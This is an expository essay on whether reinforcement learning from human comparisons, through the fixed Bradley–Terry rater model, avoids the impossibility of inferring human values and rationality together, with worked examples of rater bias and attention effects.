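# Whether learning from human comparisons escapes the impossibility of inferring values and rationality together

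## The impossibility result and how RLHF learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it where they cannot write down what makes an output good. Most people can pick the kinder of two replies fairly easily, for example, but would struggle to state a rule that always picks the same one. RLHF uses many such choices to produce a score for any output, and the developer then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. People often describe that score as a record of what people prefer, or even of what they value.

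An older field, inverse reinforcement learning, tried to have computers infer people's values, or goals, from their behaviour. Researchers usually assumed that people pursue their goals well, apart from random slips. But people also make mistakes that follow patterns, such as putting things off, forgetting, and repeatedly misjudging odds in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who has to infer both the goals and the mistakes cannot determine either from behaviour alone, because any goals fit any behaviour under some account of the person's irrationality.

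RLHF seems to avoid this impossibility. It collects people's judgements instead of observing their behaviour, and it assumes a fixed formula for how their choices depend on value, so nobody has to infer their mistakes. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick noted in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that papers on RLHF hardly mention inverse reinforcement learning, although learning a reward from behaviour and learning one from comparisons are closely related problems.

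### Policies, planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann work in a simplified world of states, actions and a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action. A *policy* lists the one action the person takes in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number, here between −1 and 1, to each action in each state to represent how much the person values it. The *planner* is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It includes everything that makes someone better or worse at getting what they want, such as foresight, impatience, false beliefs and bad habits.

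A *planner–reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with values R who pursued them in the way p describes would behave exactly as π specifies.

Unlike any real observer, the observer in this set-up knows the person's whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. A shortage of data therefore cannot cause the problem.

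By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. The second half of the theorem, which they call even more trivial, is that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R gives p(R) = π. RLHF takes this second route by fixing a planner first and then finding values that fit the behaviour, which is possible whenever the planner can produce that behaviour.

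The difficulty arises even without accounts of human beings as odd as a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong gives an example in a blog post that sets out the argument informally. A machine called H has two buttons, 0 and 1, and starts by pressing button 0. An outsider has a third button, X, and each press of X makes H switch to its other button. Even when we know this whole program, three accounts of H's goals fit. H may want button 0 pressed, with X as a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want button 1 pressed, with X as a release from something that held it back (Armstrong suggests annoying social obligations). Or H may always do what it wants, and X changes what gives it pleasure.

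Two ordinary interpretations of a person's behavior can attribute exactly opposite rewards to them. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that he does hold them. The two reward functions are negatives of each other in this hand, but calling makes sense under both because the planners contain different beliefs about Bob's cards. Watching Alice in other games might well settle the matter in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that settling it this way already requires many assumptions about how people work.

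Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew of milder ambiguities before 2017. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so being unable to infer the constant or the scale from behaviour is harmless. Observing a rational agent in enough different environments resolves other ambiguities. The ambiguity between values and irrationality is not harmless, and observing more environments does not resolve it.

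It would still matter little if the rival reward functions recommended much the same actions. They can recommend opposite ones. The *regret* of a policy for a given reward function is its shortfall: the long-run value of the best policy for that reward function, minus the value of the policy in question. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that an assistant might follow without knowing the person's reward function,

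max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

So whatever policy π the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. This follows from pairing each reward function R with its negative, −R. Whatever π gains under R it loses under −R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, and one of them must be at least half that gap. This bound describes the worst case that an ignorant assistant cannot rule out, and doesn't estimate how badly a real one would do.

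### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The paper's main claim is that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the planner that ignores its input, even though that planner looks contrived. Such a preference is the usual way past theorems of this kind, which are known in machine learning as no-free-lunch theorems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and a statistician draws the smooth one.

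Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the object in question. They then construct three pairs which are compatible with any policy π and which nobody would accept as a description of a person:

- The indifferent planner, which returns π for every reward function, together with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing and simply behaves that way.
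- The greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The person is then perfectly rational, and every blunder is something they wanted.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that same reward function. The two minus signs cancel, and the person now hates everything they do and unfailingly does it.

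These degenerate pairs also have short descriptions. Given any compatible pair, including the true one, a short program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each is therefore at most a small, fixed number of bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

A related trick works on a sensible pair, one that matches human judgement about the person's biases. Negating both the planner and the reward function reverses every value but leaves the behaviour unchanged. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so favouring simpler programs cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

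Armstrong and Mindermann prove Theorem 1 from the set-up alone. Their results on simplicity hold for programming languages in which the operations just described, such as running a planner on a reward function or negating both, have short programs. This condition matters because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that reasonable languages meet their condition, but concede that what counts as a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. A difference of "almost nothing" can also matter. If a prior halves a pair's weight for each extra bit, ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. But nothing in the argument guarantees that the wrong pair is the one with the extra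 bits.

In the last step of their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Their support is qualitative. A sensible account of a person has to contain many numbers about that person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to give the size of the effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument, so any particular account includes choices that the policy does not determine. People have also looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann call that failure indicative, which seems to be as strong a claim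 as it supports.

Even if the conjecture were false and the sensible pair were about as short as the degenerate ones, an observer who preferred simpler pairs still couldn't rule out the degenerate ones or the sensible pair's negative. The conjecture makes the stronger claim that a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong answer.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still as simple as before. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one can get around this by using one of them in some states and another in the rest. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post in a series on value learning, was more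 cautious about what the result means in practice. He pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to regularisation, the penalties machine learning uses to favour simpler models. He thought the proof suggested that these would fail too.

Theorem 1 and the argument about simplicity together make up the *underdetermination result*.

### Normative assumptions

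People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to a computer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. For instance, when someone fails to reach an achievable goal, most people do not conclude that the person wanted to fail, although the behaviour alone does not rule that out.

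The same point has a form in probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, an observer needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p,

and this has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each way of being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

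When Armstrong and Mindermann wrote, it was already common to assume that planners follow *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. People choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this assumption was too strong because it has no room for systematic bias. If someone keeps making the same mistake, an observer who trusts the formula will conclude that the person likes the result. They hoped for a minimal set of assumptions, stronger than simplicity alone but weaker than Boltzmann rationality, that would let data determine the rest. RLHF, as it developed, relied on Boltzmann rationality instead.

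### From two responses to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure in three stages. In the first, the developer takes a language model that has already learned to continue text and trains it further on good answers written by people, so that it follows instructions in roughly the right style. Writing such answers is slow and expensive, and qualities like tone or tact have no single correct version to copy. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing one, so the second stage starts from comparisons.

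Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various chatbots. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, names Jacob Zuma. Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The person, called the *rater*, prefers the second answer. Training uses only the question, the two answers and the *label*, which records that the second answer won. The label does not record whether the rater cared about the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

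Some developers also ask raters how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert mentions in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale for this. He adds that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

The developer then fits a *reward model* to the labels. This is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Once trained, it can score any response to any prompt, including responses no rater has seen.

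In the third stage the developer adjusts the language model itself. The word "policy" changes owners at this point. In Armstrong and Mindermann's paper it means the person's behaviour; in RLHF it means the AI system's, that is, the probability with which the model gives each response y to a prompt x. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimisation, makes high-scoring responses more probable. Its objective is to maximise

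average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the model as it stood after the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the price of moving. Without this penalty, training can drift towards strange responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

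### The formula that links choices to scores

To get from labels to scores the developer needs a *rater model*, a formula that gives the probability of each label. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons:

P(a chosen over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

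Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the actual labels as probable as possible. In training, this amounts to minimising the average, over all labels, of the loss

−log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ].

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss on this label is about 0.31. If the model had scored it one point below, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would raise its score relative to the Zuma answer's. When the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, training the reward model is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

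The outcome is a *label score*, the score that best predicts the labels under the Bradley–Terry model. A score can do this without measuring anything the rater values.

The connection to Armstrong and Mindermann's discussion takes one step of algebra. Boltzmann rationality gives option a the probability e^(βV(a)) divided by the sum of e^(βV) over all the options. V is the value of an option to the person, and β, the *rationality coefficient*, governs how strongly value steers the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the better option wins almost every time. With only two options the sum has two terms, and dividing top and bottom by e^(βV(a)) gives

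P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(V(a) − V(b))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with r = βV. So when the person has just two options, the standard rater model of RLHF is the same planner that Armstrong and Mindermann considered too strong an assumption about human action.

The formula can be read in two ways, and the training procedure is the same under both. Read as statistics, it summarizes which responses people tend to choose over which others, and r is whatever number makes the summary fit the comparisons. Read as Boltzmann choice, it is a theory of how a person's values produce their choices, and r is those values up to scale.

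Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but its derivation starts from the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Where human comparisons enter training in 2026

Human labels are now one of several sources of training signal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. AI systems also replace human raters, a shift that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats as one of the main developments in RLHF. Sometimes a pair needs no judge. Lambert gives the example of asking for a description of the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write in lowercase and once without, and marking the lowercase answer as the better response to the full request. He reserves human preference for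 questions that have no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

Company documents from 2026 show that two of the three leading American developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic says its later training aims for behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a separate document, so the raters' choices are evidently not the only source of the values it wants in the model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "human-preference data" alongside instruction data and reinforcement learning data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses the same phrase.

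OpenAI discloses less. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals, from users' interactions with its products, and from other AI models. Neither account mentions human comparisons, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used them. OpenAI has had the means to collect them, as Lambert shows by reproducing a screen on which ChatGPT gives a user two answers side by side.

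### The question

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer starts from a policy and looks for both a planner and a reward function. A developer who uses RLHF starts from labels, uses the Bradley–Terry model as the planner, and solves only for the scores. Because the planner is fixed in advance, nobody can make an arbitrary reward function fit the labels by choosing a planner to suit it. In that sense, the first half of Theorem 1 does not apply to the developer.

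The developer may have assumed the wrong planner, though. If so, the labels might show a pattern that no set of scores can produce under the Bradley–Terry formula, and enough data would expose the mistake, as it would for any bad statistical model. But the labels might also fit the formula perfectly while the scores track something other than what the rater values, and then more labels would not reveal the error. Does the Bradley–Terry model turn the underdetermination result into an ordinary modelling error, which comparison data could detect and correct, or does it contain an assumption about the link between choice and value that no comparison data can test?

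## What comparisons reveal once the rater model is fixed

The best argument for RLHF is that fixing the planner removes the freedom on which Armstrong and Mindermann's proof depends. If two responses have scores one point apart, the Bradley–Terry formula requires raters to choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. If they choose it 90% of the time, those scores are wrong, and the developer can't adjust the planner to make them fit. The second half of Theorem 1 still guarantees that some reward function fits, but it doesn't establish how many do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all the reward functions that fit are closely related.

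### From choice frequencies to score differences

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds of choosing a over b are e^r(a) / e^r(b), so

log [ P(a chosen over b) / P(b chosen over a) ] = r(a) − r(b).

Anyone who knows how often raters choose a over b can therefore calculate the difference between the two scores. These differences add up along a chain. If raters choose a over b 73% of the time and b over c 88% of the time, then a is one point above b and b is two points above c, so a is three points above c, even if nobody has compared a with c.

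*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition under which at most one set of scores for the responses to a prompt fits the choice probabilities, apart from a constant that can be added to every score. The comparisons must link all the responses, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, a different constant can be added to each group's scores, so the labels don't determine which group is better.

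Raters in RLHF usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't link answers to different prompts. A different constant can therefore be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predicted labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that these constants don't affect training either, because reward functions that differ only by them lead to the same best policy. For example, adding ten points to every answer to the question about South Africa's president would not change which answers training favors. The label score is therefore *identified*, meaning that, given the formula, unlimited data would determine it except for changes that make no difference to its use.

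Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically contain only one label for each pair, so nobody observes how often raters would choose a over b. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from labels on similar prompts and responses.

How well this works depends partly on which comparisons the developer collects. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the picture of dots and lines to a numerical measure called *connectivity*. Two candidate score functions can disagree both on the pairs that raters compared and on the responses the developer wants to score. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first disagreement to the second, across any two candidate functions. When it is near zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons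 and still differ widely on the responses the developer wants to score.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all four on general instruction-following questions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's judgements as the standard. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked about 82% of the test pairs correctly. The figure was 78% for the model trained on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity but the smallest score gaps, and 74% and 75% for the two trained on datasets that emphasise safety. A developer can reduce such coverage problems by collecting more suitable comparisons, whereas the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper could not infer values and rationality together even with complete data.

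### What different kinds of data determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study a more general setting where people compare *trajectories*, whole sequences of states and actions. A trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. They ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, since no amount of that data could distinguish them. They also ask whether this ambiguity matters. If all the reward functions that fit the data have the same best policy, a developer who only wants that policy doesn't need to know which reward function is right.

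Suppose people choose between trajectories by the Boltzmann formula with a known β. If they compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, down to single steps, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories, the data determine the reward only up to a change called *potential shaping*.

Potential shaping works like a refundable deposit. Give each state s a credit Φ(s), and let γ be the factor that discounts the future. The reward for moving from s to s′ then changes by

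γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose we assign each state a number, with zero for terminal states, and change the reward for each step by adding the number of the state entered and subtracting the number of the state left. Over a complete trajectory, these changes cancel except for the subtraction of the starting state's number. If every starting state has the same number k, the value of every trajectory falls by k. People then make the same comparisons as before, and any two policies keep their order, although the rewards for individual steps may be quite different.

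The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. It leaves out the rewards of steps that can never happen, which none of these kinds of data can determine.

| What the developer observes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The exact value of every complete trajectory | Potential shaping with zero credit at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, with known β | Potential shaping with equal credit at every start |
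| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, and the scale of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only the scale in some environments; in others, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| An optimal policy that takes every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

The first two rows differ only by a constant. If people really choose by the formula, repeatedly asking them which of two trajectories is better reveals almost as much as having them report exact values. It reveals more than watching them act perfectly, because perfect behavior shows the best actions but may give little information about how much better they are. The remaining ambiguity doesn't change the ordering of policies, so it doesn't matter for training.

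### Why mistakes carry information

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. A rater who never makes a mistake picks the better response every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices reveal only a ranking. A Boltzmann rater's error rate also measures how far apart the values of two responses are. With β = 1, the rater picks the worse response about 48% of the time when the values differ by 0.1, and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

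Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove an extreme version of this in *Human irrationality*. They construct choices between two options in which every candidate reward function favours the same option, but by a different amount. A perfectly rational person always takes that option, so their choices reveal nothing about which reward function is theirs, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities reveal it completely.

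Systematic biases can help in a similar way. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer tried to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching this driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned, however, and an observer who is wrong about the bias can do worse than one who ignores the behaviour altogether.

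A developer can learn the size of the gap between two responses from a rater's errors only if the error rate depends on that gap and the developer knows how. If a rater presses the wrong key on one comparison in ten, whatever the responses are, the developer learns nothing about the gaps from those errors. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies heavily on the exact form of Boltzmann noise, and that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

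Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice frequencies measure importance at all. They compare fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would choose the improvement nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. The model could still distinguish them if the frequencies differed slightly. Frequencies of 99.9% and 99.99%, for example, correspond to gaps of 6.9 and 9.2 points. But measuring such a difference would take tens of thousands of labels on each pair, and a few accidental clicks would swamp it.

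### What depends on the rationality coefficient

Skalse and colleagues assume that β is known in their results for noisy comparisons. The labels depend only on β multiplied by the value gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual model sets β to 1, and that identifying β requires a calibration reward function, that is, known values for some of the options.

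Suppose raters choose a over b with probability 0.881, a log-odds of 2. A careful rater with a mild preference (β = 4, value gap 0.5) would choose a at this rate, and so would an erratic rater with a strong preference (β = 0.5, value gap 4). *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake.

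If β is the same positive number in every comparison, setting it to 1 only chooses a unit and doesn't change the order of answers or policies. Even if β differs between prompts, the ranking of answers to any one prompt stays the same.

Differences in β matter when the developer has to weigh one prompt against another. Suppose medical answers are hard to judge (β = 0.5) and limericks are easy to judge (β = 4), and raters choose the better response 88.1% of the time in both cases. The reward model gives both pairs a gap of two points, but the gap in the raters' own values is 4 for the medical answers and only 0.5 for the limericks. A developer choosing between a model with better medical answers and one with better limericks would therefore see a tie, even though the raters value the medical improvement eight times as much.

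Training makes such trade-offs even when nobody intends it to. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the examples between the start and end of the run. They also prove that no algorithm given only rankings of answers within prompts can always find the model the developer would most prefer. Their theorem assumes error-free labels, so it does not rule out using choice frequencies to measure stakes. But frequencies provide a common unit only if β is the same across prompts, which the labels alone cannot establish.

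The unknown scale also matters when the developer weighs reward against the penalty for drifting from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy for the penalised objective. In the notation used here, it gives response y to prompt x with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ).

Since r = βV, the exponent is βV/τ, and doubling β has the same effect as halving the penalty. Suppose τ = 1 and a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, which the original model gives equally often. With a score gap of 2, the trained model gives response a 88.1% of the time, exactly as often as raters choose it. If the developer had put the raters' values directly into the objective, the best frequency would have been 62% for β = 4 and 98% for β = 0.5. A developer who dislikes the result can adjust τ, so a single unknown β does little harm in practice, but no single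 τ can correct for a β that changes from prompt to prompt.

Pooling labels from several people raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ana prefers a to b by 4, with β = 0.5, and Ben prefers b to a by 0.5, with β = 4. Each chooses their favourite 88.1% of the time. If they contribute equally many labels, the two responses win equally often and the reward model scores them the same. Yet a is ahead by 3.5 in total value, if it makes sense to add up two people's values.

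In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each rater a separate β but assume that all raters share one set of values. Multiplying every score by a constant and dividing every β by the same constant leaves the probability of the labels unchanged, so they rescale the scores to a standard size after each round of fitting. Their β runs from −1 to 1, where −1 means an "adversarial" worker who tends to choose the worse response. Under this model Ben, who sincerely disagrees with Ana, could look like someone who shares her values and is trying to sabotage the data.

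If β can be negative, the labels no longer determine even the sign of the scores. Reversing the sign of every β and every score leaves the probability of each label unchanged. This is the negated planner–reward pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, with the Bradley–Terry formula as the planner. Rescaling the scores cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the reversed scores have the same size as the originals. To determine the sign, the developer needs a further assumption, such as that most raters usually choose the response they consider better. Raters' instructions and pay make that very plausible, but it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the labels would fit just as well if the raters had the opposite values and chose against them.

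### The condition on the theorems

Skalse and colleagues prove their results about noisy comparisons only for people who choose exactly as the formula describes. If people choose differently, the theorems do not show that the fitted scores measure what they value. A close fit to the labels would not show this either, because many combinations of values, attention and habit can produce the same choice probabilities, as Xing shows.

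Skalse and colleagues think the assumptions of reward-learning algorithms are unlikely to hold perfectly. They note, for example, that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. They write that in practice the algorithms are often *misspecified*, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produced the data. They leave the formal study of that case to future work.

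## The impossibility restated for pairwise comparisons

The label score is identified only because the developer assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rater model can vary along with the reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to labels almost unchanged.

### Any values fit any labels

The rater model is a function F that takes a reward function r and returns, for every pair of responses, the probability that the rater chooses one over the other. Let q be the probabilities with which real raters choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew the person's whole policy, so we assume the developer knows q exactly for every possible pair.

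For every reward function r and every q, there is a rater model F such that F(r) = q. One such model returns q for every reward function.

The three degenerate pairs have counterparts as well:

- The indifferent rater values all responses equally, and F returns q regardless. Habit alone produces the labels.
- The sincere rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the value of each response is its log-odds of beating some fixed reference response. Anything that makes raters choose a response more often counts as something they value. This is the counterpart of the greedy pair, with random slips added.
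- The perverse rater follows the same formula with a minus sign in front of the value difference, and has the negatives of the sincere rater's values.

The corresponding pairs for comparisons are as easy to build from q as the original pairs were from a policy, so the underdetermination result carries over. However, the sincere and perverse raters can produce q only if its log-odds are additive, meaning that the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C.

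### An answer that wins on tone

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is right and complete, answer B is right but incomplete, and answer C is wrong but very confident. If the rater had all the facts and reflected on them, they would value the answers at 2, 1 and 0. But C's confident tone biases the rater by 3 in its favor, so they choose as if the values were 2, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the rater picks C over A with probability 0.731, C over B with probability 0.881, and A over B with probability 0.731.

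This kind of bias is realistic. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in them.

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model to enough of these labels gets label scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, up to an added constant. These scores reproduce all three probabilities exactly, but they rank the worst answer first. If the original model gives the three answers equally often and the developer trains it on these scores with τ = 1, the trained model gives C 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%. By the rater's own values, this training lowers the average value of an answer from 1.00 to 0.58. Training on those values directly would have raised it to 1.58.

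The developer cannot see any of this in the labels, because at least four accounts of the rater fit them equally well.

| Account of the rater | Values of A, B, C | How values become choices | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values a confident tone | 2, 1, 3 | Bradley–Terry formula | C |
| Has a bias towards a confident tone | 2, 1, 0 | Bradley–Terry formula after adding 3 to C | A |
| Is perverse | −2, −1, −3 | Bradley–Terry formula with the sign reversed | B |
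| Values nothing | 0, 0, 0 | Habits that happen to give the same probabilities | None |

Tone may also be partly a value and partly a bias. If c of its 3 points are value and the other 3 − c are bias, the labels are the same for every c. Answer C is the worst of the three if c is below 1, second if c is between 1 and 2, and the best if c is above 2.

An experiment that varies only the tone does not determine c. The developer could rewrite C in a hesitant voice and ask raters to compare the two versions. The confident version would win with log-odds of 3, which is the total effect of the tone, but the developer would still not know how much of that effect comes from the raters' values.

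A preference for simple explanations does not help either. If the rater values tone, three scores explain all the rater's choices. If tone is a bias, the explanation also needs the size of the bias and a rule for recognising a confident tone. The first explanation is therefore shorter, and it ranks C first.

### Value, attention and defaults

Xing's *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, from July 2026, puts this ambiguity into a general model. In each comparison,

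log-odds of choosing a over b = η + β × (R(a) − R(b)).

R is the *deliberative reward*, the evaluation the developer wants raters to make after considering everything relevant. The *attention multiplier* β works like the rationality coefficient but can vary between comparisons, because some differences are easy to see and others take effort to find. The *default* η is a bias, unrelated to deliberative reward, towards one response. It may come from the order on the screen, the formatting or whatever catches the eye. In the medicine example, β is always 1, and η is 3 in C's favour whenever C appears.

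Xing motivates the model with *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which acquiring information lowers utility, so people acquire only as much as seems worthwhile. If each unit of information lowers utility by κ, the best strategy is to choose by a logistic formula with β = 1/κ and an added bias towards the option one already tends to pick. Xing does not claim to derive the model from this theory.

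Raters may split evenly between two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that raters rarely notice, such as a subtle error in fluent text. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the two responses equal scores in either case.

Uneven attention can make the model rank answers incorrectly even when there are no defaults. Xing's example also has three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the attention multiplier is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. Raters then choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about each pair. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B ranks above A because raters easily see that B is better than C, which raises B's score.

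No scores can match all three of these frequencies, so the fit is a compromise that depends on how often the developer compared each pair. Xing shows that when attention is low, the fit is close to a weighted least-squares solution in which each pair counts in proportion to its share of the comparisons. If one scales down all the attention multipliers in the example, A gets the highest score once the developer compares A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, even though the raters' values stay the same.

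Xing's Proposition 3 is the closest relative of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Take any candidate values v and any attention multipliers that are not negative, and let ℓ be the observed log-odds for a pair. Then set the default for that pair to

η = ℓ − β × (v(a) − v(b)).

Substituting this into the model gives back ℓ exactly, so the candidate values fit. For example, someone could claim that B is the best answer about the medicines, with values of 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. With β = 1, the labels exactly match those of a rater who scores B three points below its value because something about it is off-putting. Unlike the planner that ignores its input, this rater responds to value in the ordinary way and has one bias.

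If the developer rules out defaults but lets attention vary between comparisons, any values that put each pair in the order the majority chose will fit, however far apart the values are. For example, C could be worth 100, A 1 and B 0, provided raters pay very little attention to comparisons involving C.

Xing argues that a prior, a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity on their own. A larger model can at best match the choice probabilities, and in the medicine example three numbers already match them. More labels only make the estimates of those probabilities more precise. A prior does produce an answer, but the labels can't be used to check it. If a developer starts out thinking that tone is nine times as likely to be a bias as to be something raters value, a million labels won't change those odds, because both explanations give every label the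 same probability.

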